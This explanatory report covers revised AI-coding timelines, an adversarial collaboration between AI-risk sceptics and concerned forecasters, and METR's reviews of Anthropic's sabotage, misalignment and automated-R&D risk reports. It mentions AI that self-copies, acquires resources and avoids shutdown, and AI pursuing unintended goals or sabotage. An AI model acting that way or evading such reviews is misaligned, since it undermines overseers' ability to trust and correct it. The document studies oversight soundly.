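| New data | 0.6 years, from slow growth in 80% horizons | METR's larger task set and three newer models | Surveys of programmers, company revenue |
| Corrected error | Part of 2 years, from overstating AI's help with research | None reported | An approximation that made dates slightly early |
| New model form | Rest of those 2 years, plus 1 for computing used in experiments | None | Two more ways to date the AC |
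| Changed judgement | 1 year for slower growth in computing and staff, 0.4 for other inputs | Shorter doubling time, lower requirement for the AC | New guesses, and weights for each method |

The December figures come from the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which compares the two models using Lifland's median inputs and accelerating time horizons in both. The date moved from January 2027 to December 2031. Against the version of the old model with steady growth, the delay was about three years. Only 0.6 of the five years came from the measurements that the April 2025 forecast had presented as its starting point. About two came from revising the assumption that AI would greatly speed up research before it could automate coding. The early date had depended heavily on that assumption, which was partly mistaken because the old model left out diminishing returns to research and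 contained the interpolation bug that the authors fixed after titotal's critique.

In April 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the AC from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo had cut his doubling time for the horizon from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland had cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon required for an AC from three years to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

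A four-month doubling time shortens each doubling by a month and a half, or about 15 months over ten doublings. Lowering the requirement from three years to one removes only about 1.6 doublings, which take about six months at the new pace. Lifland's forecast moved slightly further than Kokotajlo's, although Lifland did not lower the requirement. The shorter doubling time was therefore probably the main cause of the revisions. It was based partly on measurement and partly on a judgement about how much weight to give recent models.

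### Replacing the main evidence

By August the project had come to see time horizon as a poor guide to the AC, because nobody knew what horizon an AC needs or how fast the trend would accelerate. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two alternatives. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. The other, which they weighted most heavily, uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers.

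An uplift of 1 means no help, so their simplest version assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate:

months to AC = D × log2((U_AC − 1)/(U_now − 1))

D is the doubling time in months, U_now is today's uplift, and U_AC is the uplift at which a company would rather lose its programmers than its AI. Kokotajlo's values are 5 months, 2 and 20, which give 21 months, or May 2028. In the next table, one value changes at a time.

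| Change to Kokotajlo's values | Months to AC |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Uplift of 32 at the AC, as in the full model | 25 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months, from surveys of Anthropic's staff | 15 |
| Uplift of 4 today, from the same company's staff | 13 |
| Uplift of 1.2 today, the top of METR's measured range | 33 |
| Uplift of 1.04 today, the bottom of that range | 44 |

The definition of the AC now makes little difference, which was the purpose of the change, and today's uplift matters most. The low figures come from an experiment that METR believes understated the benefit, because programmers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. The high figure comes from employees' estimates of their own speed. The surveys behind the 3.5 months also differ, since the earlier one gives a median for heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the later one gives a geometric mean. Kokotajlo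 chose a slower pace partly because two researchers he respects thought the surveys were too optimistic.

All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him slightly more confident. The methods share a model, its forecast of computing growth and one person's guesses, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent estimates would be. Lifland and colleagues wrote that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views when choosing inputs, although they tried not to look at the results first. Lifland did look at the simple uplift model's results before setting his inputs.

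The August medians are also for a slightly different question. After finding that they had not all been assuming the same thing, the three authors decided to forecast what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown. Some of the half-year shift may come from this change.

### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* made predictions specific enough for its authors to check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on the measurable ones had run at about 65% of the forecast pace. They had raised the estimate to about 75% by July 2026, and they raised it to between 70% and 90% in August.

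The average combines very different results. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, was 74.5% in mid-2025, while the prediction in the scenario was 85%. METR's 80% time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the April 2025 model that matched the scenario, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the misdrawn graph most readers saw.

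The result also depended on the method of averaging. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while averaging individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The blog Second Thoughts objected that the headline figure mostly reflected measures such as benchmarks and data centres, while the estimated uplift was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo explained that they had lowered their estimate of how useful AI was in early 2025, so the real figures were behind the scenario from the start.

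Kokotajlo used the grade to make another forecast. In the scenario, AI automates coding 1.75 years after the scenario's publication in April 2025. At 75% of that pace, this would take 1.75/0.75 = 2.3 years and happen in mid-2027. At 65% the date is late 2027, and at 17% it is 2035. Most of the metrics imply a date within about a year of the scenario's, but the one most directly related to automating coding does not.

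### Responding to evidence or drifting

A good forecaster should revise in both directions. Someone who gives an event a 50% chance can't expect new evidence to raise that figure on average. If they think there is an 80% chance that they will soon say 55%, they must expect to say 30% in the other 20% of cases, because 0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 30% = 50%. Steady movement one way over many revisions suggests an early mistake that the forecaster could have found. But a forecaster who follows the mood of the moment will also go back and forth, so revisions in both directions aren't enough to show that a forecaster is good.

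Statements made in advance about what would change a forecast are better evidence of what it rested on. In December 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that continued fast growth in time horizons and a fourfold rise in AI revenue would move his date earlier, and that reliable data on coding uplift might lead him to rebuild the model around it. Horizons and revenue then grew quickly, his date moved earlier, and the project made uplift its preferred method. But he had also written, after mentioning his private information, that he expected his next revision to move the date somewhat earlier, so the public data may not explain the whole change.

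The record of Lifland's beliefs is more mixed. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), his median for AI that matches top experts at nearly everything was 2035 in mid-2024. It fell to 2032 after he saw early results from the timelines model, and to 2031 by April 2025. Corrections to the model moved it to 2033, and early results from the replacement model moved it back to 2035 by November 2025. The modelling clearly drove his view, but after about a year and a half his median was the same as at the start. He could not fully remember why he had originally moved to 2035, and thought it was partly from spending time with people who expected AI sooner.

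Other forecasters changed their minds at about the same time. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes many experts moving to later dates during 2025 and back to earlier ones in 2026. They were all watching the same coding agents improve, and many of them talk to one another, so they may have moved together because they saw the same evidence or because they influenced one another.

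In August Kokotajlo gave an 80% chance that the AC would arrive between January 2027 and April 2030, a span of just over three years. His median had moved by about two years in the previous eight months, which is a reason to think the span is too narrow.

The AI Futures Project's forecasters share a model but publish different forecasts. In August their median dates for the AC were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. The gap is far wider at the 90th percentile, which is April 2030 for Kokotajlo and October 2070 for Lifland. Kokotajlo mostly accepted the model's output, while Lifland allowed for undiscovered mistakes in it. Another few months of benchmark results will not show which of them is right about that.

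## What happens when people who disagree look for the source of their disagreement together?

Kokotajlo and Lifland share a model, so they can compare their settings and see where their dates diverge, but most people who disagree about AI risk have no model in common. A critic working alone can delete an argument from a report and recompute its number, but can't find out whether the authors would change their minds without that argument, or what would persuade them. In an *adversarial collaboration*, opponents run a joint study and agree in advance which evidence would move each of them.

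In an adversarial collaboration, as Mellers, Yuan and colleagues describe it in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, opposing scientists jointly design decisive tests. The forum post *There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x-risk* credits the term to Daniel Kahneman, whose 2001 experiment on the Linda question, run with a critic, was an early example. Opponents in these collaborations seldom win each other over. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had tried the method. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated, in some cases because they had learned when each side's theory held.

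Nobody can run a decisive test of whether AI will destroy humanity by 2100, so people who disagree about it can only look for cruxes, which here are earlier events that would change their estimates.

### A tournament and its sequel

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on particular dangers, such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3% and 0.38%. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed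 the other's views in four months of discussion.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a smaller, more intensive study that the institute ran in April and May 2023 to find out what was driving the disagreement. The team recruited 11 sceptics who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament, explained their forecasts well and worked well with others. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI. The team expected them to put the risk above 10%, and found them mainly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study.

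Over eight weeks, the median sceptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics read essays on AI risk and questioned outside experts. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with an opponent, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. Together with the researchers, the participants produced about 250 ideas. The researchers turned 33 into questions that participants spent about ten minutes each on, and chose four for them to spend about an hour each on.

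The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stays below one million or the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year.

| Chance of catastrophe | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
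| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public had reacted to GPT-4, which had just come out. Much of the small convergence therefore came from the news and would probably have happened without the study.

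### Two measures of a crux

An event can matter enormously if it happens and still be a poor crux, because it almost certainly won't. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore weighted each possible change of mind by its probability. The *value of information* (VOI) of a question is how much one person expects to learn about the catastrophe from the answer. The following formula reproduces their worked examples:

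VOI = H(p) − [c·H(p1) + (1 − c)·H(p0)], where H(p) = −p·log p − (1 − p)·log(1 − p)

Here p is the person's current probability of the catastrophe, c is their probability of the crux event, and p1 and p0 are their probabilities of the catastrophe if the crux event does and doesn't happen. H measures uncertainty and is zero for someone who is certain. Dividing VOI by H(p) gives the question's value as a fraction of the value of learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen.

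The *value of discrimination* (VOD) is how much two people expect the answer to reduce their disagreement. For estimates a and b, this formula for disagreement also matches the published examples:

D = (a − b) · log[a(1 − b) / (b(1 − a))]

D is the sum of what each person would expect to gain, on a standard scoring rule for forecasts, by switching to the other's estimate if the other were right. VOD is the current D minus the average D after the answer is known, so it is negative if the answer would increase their disagreement on average.

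The best crux for narrowing disagreement was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced AI models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". The researchers did the calculations for a typical pair of participants, whom they called Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
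|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that METR finds these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe, current estimate | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Catastrophe, if METR finds them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Catastrophe, if it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The answer is worth about 1.4% as much as an oracle to Yael, but only about 0.01% as much to Blake, because neither answer would change Blake's mind much.

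To get the VOD, Rosenberg and colleagues combined the two probabilities of the finding by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 22%. The average gap after the answer is then 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, one point less than now. But they report a reduction of 1.2 points, apparently because they applied the 5.35% fall in D to the gap in percentage points. Either way, the best crux they found would remove about a twentieth of the disagreement.

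Even that expected one-twentieth reduction in the gap depends on Yael overestimating the chance that METR will find something. Weighted by her own 31.5% probability that it will, her forecasts of 30.5% if it does and 19.4% if it doesn't average to her original 22.9%, as they must for a consistent forecaster. The gap shrinks only because the calculation gives some weight to Blake's lower probability. Most of the expected convergence comes from the case in which METR finds nothing and Yael's forecast falls while Blake's stays the same.

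### What would move each side

The groups would learn from different events. Each figure below is a group's median, so the figures in a row may not be exactly consistent with each other.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if it happens / if not | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR finds the dangerous abilities | 1% | 1% / 0.1% | 25% | 25% / 22.8% |
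| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 5% | 1% / 0.02% | 30% | 28% / 16.7% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 20% | 6% / 32.4% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% |
| AI solves novel maths problems | 20% | 0.12% / 0.1% | 10% | 20% / 23.8% |
| US growth averages 4% a year | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 25% | 25% / 25% |

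Each group's most informative question was whether the people it already trusted would change their minds. The researchers think participants saw such a change as a sign of new evidence, rather than planning to defer to their peers. The sceptics didn't trust alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems do what people intend, in this way. If alignment researchers stayed worried, the concerned group would become more worried and the sceptics would not react, so this question would widen the gap for a typical pair by about 10%.

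Faster economic growth, a common subject in arguments about AI, did little better. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%. But the participants disagreed about what such growth would mean for the risk of catastrophe, so agreeing on a growth forecast could leave two people further apart on that risk. Ten thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, since it would show how powerful AI had become. Eight thought it would make catastrophe less likely, since people would have had to control AI well enough to profit from it, and four saw no effect.

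### The explanations that survived

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. After the tournament, Scott Alexander had suggested that many participants were barely familiar with the arguments about AI. Rosenberg and colleagues mostly rejected the explanation that the groups in their own study hadn't engaged with or understood each other, because each could summarise the other's best arguments in a survey. They call their evidence against it moderate in their summary and strong in their conclusion. Moderate seems right, because a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's online announcement noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the first point on the concerned group's own list, that survival requires many things to go right. A stricter test would have mixed genuine arguments with opponents' versions and checked whether judges could tell them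 apart.

The VOD figures were small, so different expectations for the years before 2030 explained little of the disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues found much more support for the explanation that the groups had different expectations about the longer term. Both groups thought AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. But the concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still need people, slow progress in robotics and delays in adoption.

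They also agreed more about bad outcomes over the next thousand years. The question covered extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in well-being, caused either by AI itself or by its misuse.

| Chance of at least one such outcome | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Over the whole period | 30% | 40% |

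The sceptics' medians for the three periods sum to about 40%, not to their overall median of 30%, because medians don't add. The two groups also have similar totals but disagree about the kind of harm. The median probability that AI intentionally causes extinction by 2100 was 0.02% among the sceptics and 12% in the other group. Widening the question therefore made the groups look closer partly by adding harms on which they had never disagreed much.

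The last explanation was a difference in worldview. Both groups reasoned that long chains of events rarely happen, but the sceptics thought extinction needs a long chain of failures, while the concerned group thought survival needs a long chain of successes. A reader of Carlsmith's estimates can write out either chain from the same premises, and each group started from a different one. The sceptics also trusted precedent and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, which summarises an interview with Ezra Karger, one of the study's leaders, describes the sceptics as seeing change as gradual and the world as resilient, and the concerned as expecting abrupt shifts.

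*Why They Disagree* (2025) reached similar conclusions without any collaboration. It used an algorithm to extract the arguments that prominent optimists and pessimists had made on the Lex Fridman podcast, and found that they differed mainly about causes and predictions rather than morals. An outsider can therefore map much of a debate from public statements. The collaboration also showed how large each expected change of mind was, and that most were tiny.

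Rosenberg and colleagues later published the study in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025). The new subtitle refers to the "limits" of adversarial collaboration instead of its "potential and pitfalls".

### How the forecasters have done since

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall. On AI, the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that respondents underestimated progress, especially the superforecasters. Superforecasters had expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts had expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached a gold-medal score in 2025. According to the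 Longterm Wiki, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the AI progress that occurred, and experts 24.6%.

The same pattern continued in 2026. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with events over the previous 18 months, including some forecasts Todd had made for a panel run by the institute. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and experts underestimated it by less. Most forecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and it had reached $100 billion by July. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment. Todd had argued in 2025 that AI might soon match human abilities,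 so the conclusion favors Todd's earlier view, but the figures are easy to check.

How much we can learn about extinction risk from the sceptics' benchmark misses depends on why they underestimated progress. If a general belief that the world changes slowly produced both their benchmark forecasts and their date of 2450, the misses count against both. But the sceptics already expected very capable AI this century, and their low estimates also rested on doubts that AI would want to kill everyone or could manage it, which faster progress on benchmarks doesn't address. One of the 33 crux questions was whether AI would solve novel maths problems, and AI has since solved hundreds of open ones. In 2023 the sceptics had said that this would barely change their estimate, and the concerned group had said it would slightly lower theirs.

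Someone who trusted the two groups equally would put the risk at about 10%, midway between 20% and 0.12%. Treating the ratio of 24.6 to 9.7 as the full strength of the evidence would give the concerned group 72% of the weight and raise the estimate to about 14%. Using all 38 questions, on which the groups roughly tied, would leave it at about 10%. Both calculations assume that skill over three years carries over to 2100, which nobody has shown. They also treat the tournament's experts as the concerned group of 2023, though they were mostly different people.

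### How far to trust the stated cruxes

With 11 people in each group, one or two answers can move a median, and Rosenberg and colleagues couldn't reliably rank most of the questions against one another. The choice of participants probably also made agreement less likely. The sceptics were people whose estimates were still below 1% after a four-month tournament, so the arguments had already failed to persuade them. The study didn't invite people with intermediate estimates, who might have changed their minds.

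The 2030 deadline also limited how strong a crux could be. A sceptic who puts catastrophe at 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of their estimate ever rising above 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Any single question with an early answer was therefore likely to look weak. Participants didn't give estimates for combinations of events, so several weak cruxes might still add up to a strong one.

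A more basic problem is that people may not know what would change their minds, given how poorly they explain their own past decisions. In the study's ten-minute forecast, the concerned group's median risk estimate was 37% if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. After about an hour's work on a similar question, the median was 17%, below the group's starting point. The group now treated the event as reassuring rather than alarming, perhaps because such disasters might prompt governments to act.

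Someone looking only at the list of cruxes would also not have predicted that political attention would cause the study's largest documented changes of mind. The median concerned participant said that a US law requiring tests of AI systems before release would leave their estimate unchanged at 21%. Yet one of the three participants who cited the reaction to GPT-4 cut their estimate from 60% to 30%, partly for that reason. Strictly speaking, these results are consistent, because the group already gave such a law an 80% chance, and people change their estimates little when something they expect happens.

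### Arguments that move nobody

One commenter on the institute's announcement suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to offer a theory, so the concerned group may make long arguments because its position requires them, not because it likes theory. Another thought this was probably right, but replied that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that the group's failure to persuade people chosen for their forecasting record is a strong sign that its argument is wrong.

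The later scores weaken this reply, because the people the argument failed to persuade went on to underestimate AI more than the experts did. Their resistance is still evidence about the argument, but weaker evidence than it seemed in 2023. The concerned group resisted the sceptics' case just as firmly, so counting the people who weren't persuaded doesn't favour either side.

Removing the theoretical case for AI risk from a report would hardly have changed the sceptics' conclusion. They read the case, discussed it for weeks and could mostly restate it, but their median estimate moved by only 0.02 percentage points. They said that a demonstration of dangerous abilities would raise their estimate tenfold, so a report written to persuade them would need test results, while a report for the concerned group could rely on reasoning. An author who has heard only from readers who accept that kind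 of reasoning can easily mistake their agreement for proof that the argument is decisive.

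## What do outside reviewers find when they check a company's risk report?

The two groups in the adversarial collaboration could argue as equals because they had read the same public material. When an AI company assesses the risks of its own models, it holds most of the evidence and has a stake in the conclusion. Outsiders can *red-team* the report (search it for errors, gaps and unsupported conclusions), but only as far as the company lets them.

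Anthropic released *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) as practice for obligations it might later have under its safety policy. It published two reviews with the report, one by its own staff and one by METR. METR has since reviewed parts of the risk reports that Anthropic published in February and August 2026, and the terms of these reviews varied. The table covers METR's reviews of the sections on automated research and development (R&D) and on misalignment, meaning AI systems that act on goals their developers did not intend.

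| Section under review | When METR finished | What Anthropic shared | What Anthropic could do to the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated R&D, February report | April 2026 | A private supplement and answers to questions | Redact it or veto it (did neither) |
| Misalignment, August report | October 2026 | Only the internal version of the report | Redact it or veto it (did neither) |
| Automated R&D, August report | November 2026 | The private version of the report and extensive internal data | Redact non-public information, though METR could disclose that it had done so |

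In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called their October review "relatively lightweight" because of its narrow access. After feedback from Anthropic, they changed some wording but none of their conclusions.

In the R&D review it finished in April, METR checked whether Anthropic had explained the evidence for each major claim clearly or left gaps it could easily fill. It also checked whether the reasoning supported the claim and whether Anthropic was candid about how strong that reasoning was. Finally, METR judged whether it believed the claim, based on evidence from the report or elsewhere. It graded each problem it found as minor, significant or critical, and called a problem critical only if it was likely to change the report's key conclusion.

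METR asks about the reasoning and the claim separately, so it can accept a claim while rejecting the argument for it. The grades can mislead a reader who doesn't know this, because METR would not grade any problem in a hopeless argument as critical if it believed the conclusion on other grounds.

### A survey of 16 employees

Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 rated the risk from automated R&D as very low. The worry is that AI able to do research by itself could speed up technical progress enough to upset the balance of power between nations or, if the AI had dangerous goals of its own, to cause a catastrophe directly. Anthropic's most capable model at the time of the report was Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) gives a synopsis of the company's argument, which comes down to four steps:

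1. Anthropic's staff did not think that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with modest improvements to the tools around it.
2. Opus 4.6 therefore can't fully automate AI research.
3. AI research is an early proxy for other fields, so Opus 4.6 can't automate those either.
4. The risk of a catastrophe from automated R&D is therefore very low.

The evidence for the first step was mainly a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic relied on it because its models had already reached the top of most of its automated tests.

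METR's most damaging objection was that the survey's answer options were too coarse. On the crucial question, the lowest probability an employee could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 1% would have ticked the same box as someone who thought it was 45%. If all 16 had privately believed 45%, a risk nobody would call very low, the survey results would have been the same. METR suggested adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people write any percentage.

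The survey's wording may also have pushed employees towards low answers. Anthropic titled it "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and said at the top that it was a main input in deciding whether the model had reached ASL-4, a level on the company's scale that calls for stronger safeguards. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR rated this problem minor.

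Five of the 16 participants did not choose the lowest option at first. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that no participant believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to suspect strong pressure. But Anthropic did not follow up with the other 11, so it could catch misreadings that made the model seem closer to the threshold but not ones that made it seem further away.

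METR also doubted that employees can judge such things accurately. In METR's 2025 randomised trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. METR was particularly sceptical of people's guesses about how much a model they had barely used could improve with better tools.

METR rated the small sample as only a minor problem. That seems right, because even a thousand answers to the same question would have left the probability anywhere between 0% and 50%.

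METR's other objections concerned the later steps. It thought AI research probably is an early proxy for other fields, but Anthropic had not explicitly argued this, and METR lacked the expertise in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to check. The link between automation and danger was weaker still. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction, research would not be fully automated, but it could go dramatically faster. Ruling out full automation therefore doesn't rule out the acceleration that makes automated R&D dangerous. METR agreed that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate R&D and that the risk was very low, but it was uncertain whether the inability to fully automate R&D was enough to show that the risk was low.

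METR wrote two versions of its review, and the differences between them reflect Anthropic's response. In the original, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one, since one of the five employees had never directly answered the question. Accurately summarized, 15 people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not answer. METR dropped this objection from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the summary and to add the word "modest" to its description of the tool improvements. Both changes make the description of the survey more accurate, but they don't address METR's four significant objections to the reasoning, which remain in the updated version.

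### What supported the conclusion instead

METR agreed with the report's conclusion, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in the original report. It agreed because its own evaluations of Opus 4.6 had since come in, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of science. Material that Anthropic shared privately, such as examples of the model's mistakes, also helped, but METR said it was not sufficient alone.

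A removal test shows that the outside evidence drove METR's conclusion. Without it, METR would have asked for much more information and might have graded some of the problems as critical, whereas removing the survey would not have changed the conclusion. Most of the outside evidence can't have been Anthropic's reason for its own conclusion in February, because the months of public use had not happened yet.

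Public use provides fairly strong evidence that Opus 4.6 cannot automate a field of research. Suppose a reader starts with a 5% chance that it can, and thinks that if it could, there would be a 90% chance of someone showing this publicly within a few months. When nobody does, the 5% falls to about 0.5%. This method depends on many people having access, so it cannot provide evidence about a model that a company keeps internal. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than its best public one and did not plan to release it.

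In its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. But it called several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis, and said it was more confident in the conclusion because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

### The Nimrod safety case

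A trouble-free record can also stop people from looking for problems. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The most likely cause was leaking fuel that touched a hot-air pipe.

A few years earlier the Ministry of Defence had commissioned a safety case for the Nimrod, a document arguing from evidence that the aircraft was safe enough to use. BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, did most of the work, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, examined the safety case for the government and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. He found the safety case full of errors and called it the best missed opportunity to prevent the accident. It rated a fuel leak in the relevant part of the aircraft as improbable,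 although the fleet was having dozens of leaks a year. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, but gave its customer the impression that the job was complete. QinetiQ signed the work off without checking it properly.

Haddon-Cave traced much of this to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. People who already believed this treated the analysis as paperwork. The stated support for the aircraft's safety was a large engineering study, but they trusted the aircraft because of its record, so no finding in the study was likely to change their minds.

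The record was weaker evidence than it seemed. A failure with a 5% chance each year has a 21% chance of not happening in 30 years, and a risk that rises as parts wear out is even easier to miss.

METR's reliance on months of uneventful public use is somewhat similar to this, but METR gave the record as its reason, so readers could judge it. A skill that millions of users might stumble on is also harder to miss than a leak inside a fuselage. But the record is much weaker evidence about rare accidents, or about the next model, which may arrive within months and behave differently.

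Haddon-Cave recommended replacing safety cases with shorter, simpler "risk cases". A reader can also ask a report's authors which finding would have changed their conclusion. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) makes nearly the same request. It recommends that Anthropic spell out which evidence is critical, meaning that the conclusion would change if the evidence turned out differently. This is close to the definition of a driving consideration. METR graded the omission as a minor problem, as its scale requires, because the omission doesn't make the conclusion wrong.

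### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

By August 2026 the debate had moved from whether AI could replace researchers to how much it was speeding them up. METR's objection was not the only reason, since Anthropic had already been monitoring for acceleration in February. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* includes an updated threshold for the automation of AI research.

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied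 a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The two versions are compatible, since a central estimate just under 2 is still below 2, but they lead to different beliefs. Suppose the central estimate is 1.97, with an uncertainty of about 20% either way (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale). The chance that the true factor is above 2 is then 47%. Lowering the central estimate to 1.8, to allow for Anthropic's suspicion that its figure was too high, still leaves a 30% chance. Someone who had read only the public sentence would probably have put that chance close to zero.

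Anthropic's policy sets an early warning threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low. It disputed whether those models were still below the threshold, and thought it plausible that they had already crossed it. The two judgements are compatible because an early warning should come before the danger does.

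This time METR accepted the main conclusion but questioned a smaller one that looked settled in the public version. It could do so only because it had read both versions. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further after reading her colleagues' separate assessment of Anthropic's pace in October, in which they estimated a speed-up of about two. She wrote, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already.

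Sam McCandlish, who oversees Anthropic's safety policy, said in response to that assessment that he shared many of METR's conclusions, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. On November 10, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It cited its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than its observations of current models. The policy allows either basis. Anthropic thus reached the conclusion METR had thought plausible, but it gave a different reason and did not concede in the filing that the August wording was wrong.

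### Access, time and the number of reviewers

METR can check only what a company shows it. It said that in its 2025 pilot it had taken many of Anthropic's statements on trust, and that its methods would not work against a developer trying to game the review. It has since gained more access and better terms. In April 2026 it wanted to move towards letting companies redact reviews but not veto them, and the terms it published with its November review mention only redaction. Even then, according to Brinsa, METR assessed Anthropic's pace from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

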